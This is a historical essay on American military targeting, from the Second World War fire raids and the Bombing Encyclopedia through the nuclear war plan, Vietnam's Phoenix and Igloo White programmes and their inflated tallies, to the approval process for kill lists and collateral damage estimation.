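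The group concluded that Japanese industry had no strategic bottlenecks comparable to the German oil plants. Much of Japan's war production took place in small workshops scattered through cities that burned easily. Analysts could not write an aiming-point report on each workshop, but they could list a whole city as a single target. Haywood Hansell, who had commanded the bombers attacking Japan from the Mariana Islands, argued that the group turned to fire raids because they were "easier to perform and measure". Hansell had a personal interest in this argument, because he had lost that command in January 1945 after his attempts at precision bombing disappointed his superiors. The Committee of Operations Analysts, an earlier body of businessmen, lawyers and academics, had already recommended urban industrial areas as targets, alongside shipping, steel and aircraft plants.

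Japan Air Raids, an online archive, holds target charts that the bombers' intelligence section produced between January and August 1945. They show the air force shifting to destroying entire cities with incendiary bombs. Fire destroyed about 15 square miles of Tokyo in the raid on the night of 9 March. The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the whole air campaign, including the two atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 people in Japan.

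### The Bombing Encyclopedia

After the war the Survey warned that a similar lack of target intelligence at the start of another war might be disastrous. At the end of 1945 the air force set up a Strategic Vulnerability Branch to decide in peacetime what its bombers should attack in any country that might become an enemy. James Lowe, the branch's director of research, had worked in the Joint Target Group. He found there that most of the facts about Japanese industry had never been secret. They were scattered among government files, banks, insurance companies, engineering offices and religious organisations, and the difficulty was sorting them.

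The branch's solution was the Bombing Encyclopedia of the World. Staff plotted each potential target on a map and gave it a number. They coded facts such as its location, workforce, output and raw materials as holes punched in an IBM card. An analyst could feed the cards through a tabulating machine and get a list of every target that met chosen criteria. Lowe called this a "run". One run might list all the fighter factories near Moscow, and another all the plants of any kind in a region. Lowe said analysts could use this method to reduce 70,000 possible targets in a country to the 70 or even the seven that an air force was able to attack and that mattered most.

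Lowe also promised results "without error". At best, this was true of the sorting. The machine would return a wrong or outdated entry as readily as a correct one, and outdated records have since led to bombs hitting the wrong buildings.

The file grew quickly. According to the geographer Derek Gregory, on the blog Geographical Imaginations, work began in January 1946 with the Soviet Union, and staff punched cards for 5,594 targets in six months. The air force intelligence writer Outten Clinard gives a lower figure for 1946, about 2,000, perhaps because his count dates from earlier in the year. Both describe growth after that, and Clinard's *Developments in Air Targeting* reports more than 78,000 entries by 1959. He explains that more destructive weapons had made it necessary to extend targeting to places and installations that planners had previously left out.

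By then the data were on magnetic tape. For each target an analyst filled in a standard form with boxes for its name, position, elevation, roof area and output, and a code showing which military command had nominated it. Clinard was enthusiastic about the system but worried that analysts who spent their time coding facts for a machine might take a "mechanical approach" and lose their feel for what the facts meant. He also admitted that the air force's target office had no central library, so no analyst could be sure of having seen every relevant document.

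Henry Nash, who nominated targets for the encyclopedia and later became a professor of political science, wrote a statement of about 50 words on the strategic importance of each target he nominated. Looking back, he asked how he and his colleagues could calmly plan to burn vast numbers of strangers to death. He attributed this partly to the division of the work into small tasks, partly to the reassurance of committees and special security clearances, and partly to the technical interest of the calculations, which made the effect on people seem incidental. Nash called this the "bureaucratization of homicide". His account is one man's recollection, but Clinard's article gives it slight support, since fatalities appear there only as one output of a computer model.

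The air force later renamed the file the Basic Encyclopedia. Gregory notes that its numbers still identify fixed targets in American target folders, which are now computer files. By 1993, when Schmidt was writing, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintained an automated installation file with detailed information on thousands of potential targets.

### From the file to the nuclear war plan

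In 1957 the Joint Chiefs based the atomic sections of American war plans on the Target Data Inventory, another product of the same data. Two years later the inventory had more than 14,000 entries, including over 9,000 installations and 4,500 "populated places". Planners could feed a proposed pattern of nuclear explosions into a computer model covering 58,000 targets and geographical areas. The model would calculate the probable blast damage to some 9,000 targets and the number of people who would be killed in each of 40,000 areas.

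A declassified study gives an idea of what such lists contained. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's nuclear bombers, prepared it in June 1956 to estimate how many weapons it would need in 1959. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published it in 2015. The study is not a final war plan, and censors removed the numbers of weapons, but it lists more than 1,100 airfields in the Soviet bloc, each with a priority number, and over 1,200 cities from East Germany to China. Moscow had 179 designated ground zeros, the points at which planners aim nuclear weapons, and Leningrad had 145. Moscow's targets included factories that made machine tools and penicillin.

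The cities on the list also had targets in a category labelled "population", each with a Bombing Encyclopedia number. SAC's planners did not explain why. William Burr, who edited the documents, thinks it was probably a legacy of the old idea that bombing would break civilian morale. He says the air force's own standards ruled out intentional attacks on civilians, though its leaders accepted huge numbers of civilian deaths from attacks on military targets. Burr could not determine where in each city these targets were because the encyclopedia was still classified.

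Schmidt describes how, from the early 1960s, a single staff turned the files into a war plan. Analysts searched the installation file and removed everything in friendly or neutral countries. They compared the rest with national guidance to produce a target base, then reduced that to a National Strategic Target List. Other specialists assigned a weapon to each aiming point. The result was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, for using all of the country's strategic nuclear weapons together. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), planners estimated that the first version would kill 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

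### Damage expectancy

How many weapons a target list requires depends on how certain planners want to be of destroying the targets, which they measure as damage expectancy. According to GAO's *Strategic Weapons*, a 1991 fact sheet from Congress's auditors, damage expectancy depends partly on the Defense Department's estimates of the probability that weapons will arrive on target. According to the National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors*, planners multiply the weapon's estimated reliability by its chance of getting past the defences and its chance of destroying the target if it arrives. If these are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.92, one weapon has a chance of about 0.7 of destroying the target.

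One weapon therefore leaves the target a 0.3 chance of survival. If a second weapon succeeds or fails independently of the first, the target's chance of surviving both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the damage expectancy is 0.91. In general, n independent weapons, each with a chance p of success, give a damage expectancy of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The effect on a list of 200 targets looks like this.

| Weapons per target | Damage expectancy | Targets destroyed, on average | Weapons used |
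|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 140 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 182 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 195 | 600 |

The third round of 200 weapons destroys only about 13 more targets, or about one for every 16 weapons. High requirements were normal in practice. In 1956 SAC wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target in the air power category, which at these odds requires two weapons per target. Unredacted cites the historian David Rosenberg's evidence that the first SIOP's planners wanted up to 97 per cent for the first 200 aiming points, which requires three.

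This arithmetic assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently and that each has a 0.7 chance of success, and either assumption could easily be wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the file has the wrong position for the target, all the weapons could miss together, and adding more cannot raise the true chance of success above 0.95. If the single-weapon chance were 0.9 instead of 0.7, one weapon would meet the 90 per cent requirement.

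Critics of the first SIOP argued that its planners had set that chance too low because they counted only blast. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents their objections alongside the work of the nuclear historian Lynn Eden. Eden argues that air force analysts built their methods around blast during and after the Second World War, and that including fire would, on a very conservative estimate, double the damage from modern weapons. In November 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the president that the planners had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, complained that even the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard of damage. According to the National Security Archive, the plan assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, where a bomb of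 about 20 kilotons had exploded in 1945.

The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and were too unpredictable to plan for. A planner who must be sure of destroying a target does have reason to ignore an effect that might not happen, but Eden argues that mass fires are predictable. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode developed a method for calculating them. The deputy director of the planning staff, who considered fire "gravy", cancelled the research in the early 1990s.

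### Who should own the list?

American officers had been arguing over control of target lists since the Second World War. Schmidt describes rival wartime offices that withheld information from one another when it did not support their case. The arguments also affected what commanders saw. Rostow's unit had prepared a plan to cut the railways into Normandy by bombing bridges instead of rail yards, but the American bomber command was reluctant to interfere in tactical policy. Eisenhower chose between rail yards and oil without learning that the bridge plan existed.

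Centralising target selection did not guarantee accuracy. In July 1950, early in the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters put four officers in charge of choosing air targets. About 20 per cent of the 220 targets they selected in roughly two weeks did not exist, because the maps were faulty or the officers had misread them. Responsibility for choosing targets soon returned to the air force.

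Nuclear weapons strengthened the case against letting each command choose its own targets. During the 1950s every commander with nuclear weapons kept a separate target list. At one point, two commanders in the Far East had targeted the same 115 airfields and 40 industrial complexes, and three had targeted the same 37 airfields and seven complexes. Conferences between the commands reduced the overlap, but the stockpile was growing, and the navy was about to deploy Polaris missiles on submarines. The air force proposed that SAC control those too, and the navy refused. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2021) show that navy leaders were arguing at the time that submarines could provide the main nuclear deterrent at much lower cost, which would have reduced SAC's role.

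Glenn Kent, then an air force colonel, describes the settlement in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). He says he advised the air force to stop asking for control of the submarines and to ask instead for one plan, written by a joint staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. SAC's commander would lead the staff, with an admiral as deputy. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, agreed, and created the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in August 1960.

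The navy and army still disputed the draft plan because they thought it exaggerated how many bombers would get through and how hard Soviet factories were to destroy, and would generate demands for ever more weapons. Kent resolved this by defining the plan as only a list of which weapon went to which aiming point. Under that definition, arguments about how much damage the strikes would do, or whether it was too much, did not concern the plan itself. General Thomas Power, the SAC commander, quietly asked the navy's and army's representatives for any changes to the assignment of weapons, and accepted all of them. When Gates and the Joint Chiefs met in Omaha on 18 December 1960, Power could announce that nobody disputed the plan.

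Burke's last objection was that the Joint Chiefs had never formally received the plan. Gates submitted it to them that afternoon, told them to vote at nine the next morning, and said that if they split he would side with whoever voted in favour. All of them approved it. Kent was proud of this, and had a fair argument that separate plans were wasteful and would have been dangerous in a crisis. But a month earlier Gates had complained to Power that the planners were counting only blast, and the Chiefs approved the plan without settling whether he was right.

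## What happened when targeting was run by quota and sensor in Vietnam?

In Vietnam, American officials ran two large targeting programmes during the war and received results every month, whereas nobody could check the damage estimates in the nuclear war plan against a real attack. Under Phoenix, offices across South Vietnam kept files on suspected communist officials and worked towards a monthly quota. Igloo White used sensors and computers to predict where trucks would be on the enemy's supply routes through Laos. Both programmes reported impressive totals, which officials at the time had reason to doubt.

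### Files on a shadow government

The Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, had a political organisation as well as fighters. Its members collected taxes, recruited soldiers and governed villages in competition with the state. American officials called this organisation the Viet Cong infrastructure. Several South Vietnamese police, military and intelligence services were already pursuing it, mostly without coordinating.

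In 1967 the CIA launched a programme to bring them together. The South Vietnamese called their side of it Phung Hoang, after a mythical bird, and the Americans called their advisory side Phoenix. As Rowley (2017) explains in *The Phoenix with an Eagle's Wings*, the programme had no intelligence or forces of its own. It pooled what other agencies knew and got their units to act on it.

Most of this happened in district centres. Representatives of the local services worked in one building under the Vietnamese district chief, who usually left daily business to a deputy or the police chief. They kept an index of names, dossiers on individuals and files on areas. *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program In Vietnam* (1969), an army fact sheet for the Senate, reports about 450 American military advisers, 262 of them in districts and cities. Much of their job was teaching the Vietnamese how to collect intelligence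 and organise files. Province centres did similar work at a higher level.

On paper, the programme required a good deal of evidence against a suspect. The fullest official account is *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), which CIA staff prepared for William Colby, who had overseen the programme in Vietnam, before his confirmation hearings. Category A covered leaders, category B covered others with important jobs, and category C covered followers, including ordinary guerrillas, people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong and people who merely lived in areas it controlled. Nobody in category C was supposed to count as Viet Cong infrastructure. Before a Vietnamese official, usually the province chief, signed an order to arrest a suspect living among the population, the file had to contain at least three intelligence reports from different agencies.

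That rule was weaker than it sounds because agencies that shared a building and an index could each file a report that traced back to the same informant. The programme also paid some informants.

According to Readex, a publisher of historical archives, a computerised database tracked the details. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled "The Phoenix Program"* (1969), a reply to a critic, explains that a district chief could know how things were going locally without a series of statistics, but the manager in Saigon needed one to compare districts. It likened the accounts to double-entry bookkeeping, with the enemy organisation as a liability that every removal reduced. For judging the programme, it did not matter whether a person was removed by arrest, defection or natural death.

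The information going into these accounts was often poor. The CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (16 December 1968) reported that most field staff below province level did not know who belonged to the infrastructure, and that some of those responsible for district intelligence could barely read and write. American advisers were rejecting 30 to 40 per cent of the names the field submitted as successes. In October they rejected 766, of whom 202 were guerrillas, 50 were soldiers and 514 had done some service for the Viet Cong. Because advisers saw the names only after the field had dealt with these people, rejecting a name could correct the statistics but could not prevent a wrongful killing.

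### What "neutralised" covered

Officials recorded members of the infrastructure as neutralised when security forces killed or captured them, or when they defected to the government. Officials had at first called this "elimination". The table gives the totals from the briefing for Colby, with an added last column for the share killed.

| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Share killed |
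|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14% |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40% |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42% |
| All years | 22,013 | 33,358 | 26,369 | 81,740 | 32% |

Elsewhere in the same briefing, CIA staff called the proportion killed "quite low" and cited the 1968 figure as an example, which was by far the lowest of the five years.

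A change in the rules explains part of the later rise in the share killed, but that share had already doubled in 1969. From 1970 a captive counted only after being sentenced to at least a year, which stopped officials from claiming people who were soon released. Most sentenced captives went into administrative detention, without a trial, for an average of nine to twelve months, so many of them would not have counted under the new rule. The programme's managers said they preferred captures, because prisoners could give information, but their scoring system rewarded killing more reliably because every death counted.

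The security forces had another reason not to take prisoners. By late 1968 they were catching some suspects who had been captured once before and had somehow got free. The CIA assessment noted that the forces were "somewhat shy" of risking their lives to take these suspects alive a second time. This does not show that units killed people to meet a quota, and the published totals could not reveal it if they had.

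### The quota

The programme's goal for 1968 was 12,000 neutralisations. In October the government began a special campaign with a quota for each province. Planners deliberately set the national goal high, at 3,000 a month. Six provinces met or exceeded their October quotas in the last ten days of the month. The national total rose from 1,121 in September to 2,338 in November.

The December assessment called the early results encouraging but could not establish whether the count accurately reflected the enemy's losses. It also could not account for most of the 8,275 people captured in the first ten months of the year. Investigators tried to trace 127 captives of district rank or higher, all arrested in August and September, and by early December had found five, apparently by accident. More than 83 per cent of those neutralised had worked at village or hamlet level, and most of these were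 easy to replace. American intelligence still put the infrastructure's strength at about 82,000.

The goal for 1969 was 1,800 neutralisations a month. By the end of August the programme had recorded 12,156 against a target of 14,400, or just over 84 per cent. The October *Comments*, written by a CIA author, defended the target as an incentive, arguing that teenagers might still be playing with finger paints if schools set goals according to what pupils could already do. Its fairer point was that officials had tightened the definition of infrastructure in February, after setting the goal, so the shortfall looked worse than it was. Of those caught, 23 per cent now held district rank or higher, up from 17 per cent in February.

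The author expected the year to end within 5 per cent of the goal and took this as a sign that the goal was realistic, but the year ended about 10 per cent short. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because the people reporting the numbers knew what number their superiors wanted. The paper's own statistical annex described the goals as highly arbitrary, though not totally so, and meeting them as not enough to judge the programme by.

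### Were the files choosing the targets?

The dossiers were meant to let the government go after particular people, but in December 1968 the CIA's analysts reported that such operations were "not yet too common". When security forces picked up members of the infrastructure, it was mostly in sweeps, searches of cordoned areas, or ambushes on likely routes. In Operation Meade River, which began that November, American, South Vietnamese and Korean troops set up a cordon fifteen miles long, and officials screened the residents at a collection point. By 1 December they had captured 71 members of the infrastructure and 34 other Viet Cong, and had reported killing 334 of the enemy. Officials used blacklists in searches, but the analysts assumed that these lists omitted many important figures and included some innocent people.

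Colby's briefing makes a similar point about the dead, most of whom, according to the CIA, were killed when military forces attacked defended bases in the jungle. The agency offered this in answer to the charge that Phoenix was an assassination programme, and it is a reasonable answer if true. But it also means that the files played a small part in many of these deaths. Troops fought whoever was at the base, and somebody then had to decide which of the dead had been officials. The programme was crediting itself with the results of ordinary combat. The *Comments* openly accepted this, arguing that it did not matter in Washington which agency had produced a neutralisation.

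People sometimes stopped an operation or freed a suspect. In Vinh Binh province, local authorities forbade a raid on several important suspects because of their supposed government connections. Elsewhere, committees released detainees for lack of evidence. CIA analysts listed both the blocked raid and the releases among the programme's problems, although they also thought that some detainees were innocent. As many as 21,000 detainees were waiting for a hearing.

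Scholars still disagree about Phoenix. Rowley, who defends the programme, argues that it had badly damaged the communist organisation by 1971 and that critics such as Douglas Valentine and Alfred McCoy exaggerate its abuses. *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) summarises a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found Phoenix neither as successful nor as merciless as people often claim. It worked only where it had enough forces. After the war, though, North Vietnamese officials called it "extremely destructive" at village level. The programme probably did real damage, but the figure of 81,740 is a poor measure of how much.

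### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam itself. A group of university scientists called the Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and sensors instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the part of the plan that survived was a system of relay aircraft, a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand and some 20,000 sensors.

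Aircraft dropped most of the sensors. Acoustic ones hung in trees or stuck in the ground and picked up engines and voices. Seismic ones detected vibration, including vibration from thunder, rain and frogs. Batteries lasted only a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements. This probably explains why the air force historian Bernard Nalty, in *The War against Trucks* (2005), counts only 700 or 800 acoustic and seismic sensors in place at one time.

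The most automated use of the system was an operation called Commando Bolt, which began during the 1968–69 dry season. Officers chose a busy road, had aircraft plant strings of sensors along it, about 660 feet apart, and fixed the points on the road where bombs would fall. When a convoy passed, the sensors went off in sequence, and the computer worked out the convoy's speed and when it would reach one of those points. For example, a truck that took 45 seconds to get from one sensor to the next was travelling at about 10 miles an hour and would reach a point two miles further on in 12 minutes. An intelligence officer picked out convoys on a display, and a controller beside him, usually an experienced fighter pilot, radioed the time and place to an aircraft. The crew entered the data into a small onboard computer, which gave them the course, height and speed they needed for their bombs to land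 as the trucks arrived.

The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* argues that this was a forerunner of autonomous weapons because computers decided where and when to drop the bombs. That overstates the computers' role, since officers had chosen the aiming points, one person nominated each convoy and another directed each attack. Commando Bolt was also only one part of the campaign. The most effective truck hunters were gunships, large aircraft with guns and their own sensors, which mostly found their own targets. But the article is right that nobody in the Commando Bolt control room could see what they were attacking. An air force general told reporters in 1971 that the system never saw a truck, so aircraft covered the whole zone where the trucks ought to be.

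The North Vietnamese destroyed sensors, drove animals past them, hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical detectors, and perhaps played recordings of truck engines. The American weapons were also poorly suited to destroying trucks. The air force's small bomblets could do little harm to a truck beyond its radiator, tyres and fuel tank, and the navy's 500-pound bombs had to land almost on top of a truck to be effective.

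### Counting trucks

In the 1969–70 dry season, air force analysts credited the main Commando Bolt teams with destroying or damaging 888 trucks in 1,848 attacks. General Alton Slay later doubted that anyone could prove the operation had killed "a single truck".

The air force tried to check its claims. That season, reconnaissance aircraft flew at dawn over stretches of road where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, their photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. Some of the unconfirmed kills may have been real, since crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, and the North Vietnamese had time to drag wrecks into the jungle when weather delayed the flights. But the air force did not reduce its totals. *Kill Chain* recounts the airmen's joke that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" must have consumed the missing wreckage.

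Analysts also used fixed rules to estimate the supplies destroyed. Until 24 March 1970 they counted each secondary explosion or fire, meaning one that a bomb set off in something on the ground, as 750 pounds of supplies destroyed. They then raised the figure by a third, to 1,000 pounds, because intelligence suggested that the dumps were fuller than they had thought.

Claims rose from about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 dry season to 10,000 the next year and more than 19,000 the year after, even though the air force had by then tightened its criteria and removed 1,500 from the last figure. HistoryNet cites conservative estimates that the North Vietnamese had 2,500 trucks or somewhat more in Laos, so if the claims were accurate, American aircraft hit the whole fleet several times in a single season. In April 1971, Senate subcommittee staff remarked that the past year's claims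 greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) tried to correct the reported truck losses with a "deflation formula", which counted 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. (Air & Space Forces Magazine wrongly describes this as discounting 75 per cent of the claims.) For 1965 to 1971, the formula turned reports of 54,319 trucks destroyed and another 26,816 damaged into an estimate of about 47,600 lost. The agency suspected that even this was too high.

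1. North Vietnam had 10,000 to 12,000 trucks in the early years of the war.
2. It imported about 36,400 between 1965 and 1971.
3. It had 18,000 to 23,000 at the end.
4. It must therefore have lost between 23,400 and 30,400 from all causes.

This is only about half to two-thirds of the discounted figure. The result depends on the import estimate, which the agency warned might be too low. The historian Eduard Mark has defended the air force's claims as not absurd on their face, because they roughly match the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But if North Vietnam had lost as many trucks as it imported, its fleet would not have grown, and the CIA believed the fleet had about doubled.

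### The score as its own evidence

Phoenix and Igloo White shared the fault of being judged mainly by their own output. Phoenix's managers judged it by how many people it reported neutralising. A higher number could mean that the enemy was losing more officials, or that local police were arresting more farmers and calling them officials. A rise in Igloo White's truck count could mean more wrecks or more flashes in the dark. Nobody could tell which from the total alone, and raising the quota or flying more sorties increased both the true and the false reports. Blackett's wartime advice on convoys did not have this problem, because the Admiralty could check it against an independent count of the ships that reached port.

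The CIA discounted the Igloo White system's figures and Senate staff mocked them in print, although Baker writes that nobody outside the system had the standing to challenge them. But these critics had no control over the count, which stayed with the organisation whose performance it measured. Doubters inside the organisations had little more effect. The CIA's own analysts questioned the Phoenix count in December 1968, but ten months later another CIA author cited it as a sign of progress.

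Ground troops had the same problem with the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight. American commanders used it to judge whether they were wearing the enemy down, and officers knew that their superiors wanted high figures. A unit could not always tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer, and counting both as guerrillas made its report look better. Deaths from air strikes were even harder to count. Nalty describes a raid into Laos in September 1970 in which air strikes killed an estimated 288 enemy, twice as many as the ground troops reported killing.

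Better evidence came from sources other than the totals. Colby acknowledged in his briefing that the best information on Phoenix came from captured documents and defectors. They described a Viet Cong organisation that was much less active in many areas but whose essential leadership was relatively intact. For the trucks, the CIA had photographs of the storage parks in North Vietnam, which held more vehicles in October 1971 than analysts had ever seen there. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, some of which had come all the way down the trail without the sensors detecting them.

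## How was a person put on a kill list, and how was the strike approved?

The Phoenix files seldom led troops to a specific person. Armed drones, which can circle over a house for hours before firing, made it much easier to reach a particular person. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began to keep kill lists, vetted lists of named people the state has approved for capture or killing.

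The most detailed public reconstruction of the process is *Collateral Damage and the Administrative Process of Targeted Killings*, by Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University. It relies mainly on documents that the government filed in a lawsuit over Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda whom a drone strike later killed in Yemen. It also draws on training manuals, leaked papers, press reports and interviews. This evidence shows how officials were supposed to work, and it covers the armed forces much better than the CIA, which carried out the strikes in Pakistan. In a letter that Manes (2010) attached to a legal declaration, a Pentagon lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones "identically to weapons fired by other aircraft". McNeal could only guess whether the CIA followed the same rules.

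### Who could go on the list

In Lawfare's *How to Make A Kill-List*, McNeal sorts targets into three legal categories, which can overlap. The first is people targeted under the Authorization for Use of Military Force, a law Congress passed in September 2001 that officials read as covering al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces. The second is people targeted under a covert action finding, a president's secret authorisation for an operation. The third is enemies put forward by an allied government whose war against an armed group the United States had joined. Critics call these "side payment targets".

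The law of war also limited kill lists, because civilians who take a direct part in fighting may lose their protection from attack for only a few hours, while a list stands for months. Kill lists therefore relied instead on membership of an organised armed group, and governments disagree about what membership means. The ICRC holds that a member can be attacked at any time only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his regular job is to prepare, carry out or command attacks. The United States requires only reliable information that he belongs to the group.

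Suppose a man keeps the accounts for a Taliban unit and does nothing else. The United States would consider him a lawful target even when asleep at home, because an accountant in a regular army would be one and an armed group should not be treated better than an army. The ICRC would not, so its position requires analysts to find out what a member does, while the American one does not. American officials could therefore consider a killing lawful while other governments, looking at the same facts, considered it a crime.

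### One bomb maker among ten

Officials could legally name far more people than they had the means or the wish to attack. To choose among them, analysts asked how critical each person was to the group. McNeal gives four factors (value, depth, recuperation and capacity) and applies them to a bomb maker who is one of ten with similar skills. The output and training figures below are invented.

- **Value** is the effect of the man's death on the group's ability to mount attacks.
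- **Depth** is the group's supply of people who could take over. Nine others can do this man's work, so the immediate disruption will be brief.
- **Recuperation** is the time the group needs to get from nine bomb makers back to ten. If training takes a year, the group is one short for a year.
- **Capacity** is what he contributes. If each of the ten makes two bombs a month, his death costs the group two bombs out of 20, or 24 over the year of training, unless the others work harder.

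The wartime economists who ranked German factories reasoned in a similar way, although McNeal's "depth" is closer to what they called "cushion". Their argument for persistent attacks, applied to people, is a reason to kill several bomb makers in quick succession.

The factors can also conflict. Depth is a reason to leave this man alone, but recuperation is a reason to kill him, and McNeal adds that frequent killings might deter others from taking up the trade. McNeal mentions no minimum score and no rule for weighing the factors, so an analyst who wanted to nominate the man could probably find a reason.

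Analysts also studied al-Qaeda as a network, because it was organised more through social connections than as a hierarchy. They used informants and intercepted communications to draw diagrams of who knew and telephoned whom. A courier with no rank might be the only link between two cells, so killing him could do more damage than killing a commander. This explains some of the strikes on people whom outside observers considered insignificant. McNeal concedes that when officials start from broad legal powers and apply a broad test, everyone eventually appears to contribute something to the enemy. He answers that in practice only people of sufficient value reached the list, but the officials who drew up the list also judged their value.

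### From the folder to the baseball card

Each candidate had an electronic target folder. According to McNeal's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* in Lawfare, it held informants' reports, intercepts, pictures and floor plans of places where the person might be, the diagram of contacts, earlier operations against him, and a record of who had approved what. Analysts also listed the gaps in their knowledge, which became requests for more intelligence. Staff who had not collected the information reviewed it to catch mistakes before they reached later stages.

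The nomination then went through vetting and validation, as it would for a building, but members of several agencies took part. In vetting, they asked whether they had identified the right person, whether he was important, and whether they would lose a useful source of information by killing him. In validation, they checked that killing him would serve national policy, that he fell into one of the legal categories, and that the agency due to carry out the strike had the authority to do so. They also discussed diplomatic damage and blowback, such as the recruits the enemy might gain from the killing.

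Senior officials then voted. They could concur, concur with comments, object or abstain. A name could go forward without a unanimous vote, although objections signaled extra risk to the final approver. In the Obama administration, officials called these sessions "Terror Tuesdays". McNeal notes that during the Vietnam War the president had also approved targets at Tuesday lunches.

By this stage staff had summarised the folder on a PowerPoint slide that officials called a baseball card. It had a colour photograph and listed the person's height and weight, rank, skills, family ties and links to particular attacks. It might also give his telephone number, his vehicle, a map of where he operated and a record of his movements and contacts built from surveillance, known as a pattern of life. The card named the sources behind the intelligence. It was one of the last documents that the president,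 or the official he had delegated the decision to, was likely to see before approving the name.

An approver who had doubts could open the folder or ask for more information. But according to McNeal, approvers assumed that vetting had already removed the weak nominations, so they might not ask. The officials at the top were therefore relying on the same few reports the analysts had started with. McNeal lists the ways an official could object but gives no figures in these posts for how often an objection kept someone off the list.

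### The disposition matrix

For some years the CIA and the Pentagon kept separate lists. *Predator Empire* (Shaw, 2013) describes how Michael Leiter of the National Counterterrorism Center developed a database to combine them, which officials called the disposition matrix. Work on it began in about 2010. Each entry recorded a suspect's biography, location, known associates and affiliated organisations. It also listed ways of dealing with him, such as an extradition request, a capture operation or a drone patrol.

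The matrix was therefore broader than a list of people to kill. In principle it could make killing less likely, since an official who opened an entry would see the alternatives. Shaw, a geographer and critic of the drone campaign, instead sees it as a sign that targeted killing had become permanent. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel still said that the United States opposed such killings, and a decade later officials were looking for ways to streamline them.

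McNeal argues instead that a shared database let officials track a decision through several agencies, which made it possible to hold people to account. But an inspector would need access to the records to do that, and the records were secret.

### Estimating who else will be hurt

Even after a person was put on a list, staff had to estimate the harm to people nearby before a strike could go ahead. The fullest public guide to this is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which replaced earlier editions. The armed forces still use the method. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) describes a five-day course that qualifies analysts to apply it, and refers to a July 2024 edition.

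Staff must answer five questions before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still succeed? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Would those casualties be excessive for the expected military gain, or does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts work through up to five levels. At the first four, they draw a circle around the target and look for anything civilian inside it. Outside the circle, the risk is below a fixed limit, which at the first three levels is a 10 per cent chance of serious injury to someone standing in the open in a summer uniform. The radius also allows for error. If the weapon lands within 6 metres of its aiming point nine times out of ten, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded one equally often,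 the combined error is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 metres.

If the circle contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it contains anything civilian, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where the circle is usually smaller because the choice of weapon is narrower. For example, in a strike on a house where the bomb maker is staying, the nearest wall of the neighbouring house might be 33 metres from the aiming point and a workshop 45 metres away. The radii below are invented because the real ones are not public.

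| Level | What the analyst assumes | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon the United States has | 800 m | High: much of the town is inside |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon with a single warhead | 300 m | High: several streets are inside |
| 3 | One chosen bomb, set to explode inside the target house | 60 m | High: the neighbouring house and the workshop are inside |
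| 4 | The same bomb, judged by blast damage to nearby buildings | 40 m | High: only the neighbouring house is inside |
| 5 | The same bomb, with a count of likely casualties | 40 m | 5 casualties at night, 2 by day |

Level 4 instead requires a probability of less than 1 per cent of structural damage to nearby buildings. Analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where walls protect them from flying metal, and that the main danger is the building collapsing. If there had been a market or a park within the 60 metres, the analysts would have had to count its visitors at level 5.

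The analyst can also change the attack. Aiming at the far corner of the house might put the neighbours outside the circle. Bombs throw most of their fragments forwards, so a different direction of approach can help, and a solid building in between may shield the people behind it. In *Guest Post*, McNeal describes a 1,000-pound bomb that would kill everyone in two adjoining rooms and nobody in a third. A 500-pound bomb, or one that explodes in the far corner of the first room, might also spare the people in the second.

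### Counting the neighbours

If these measures fail, the analyst estimates the number of casualties.

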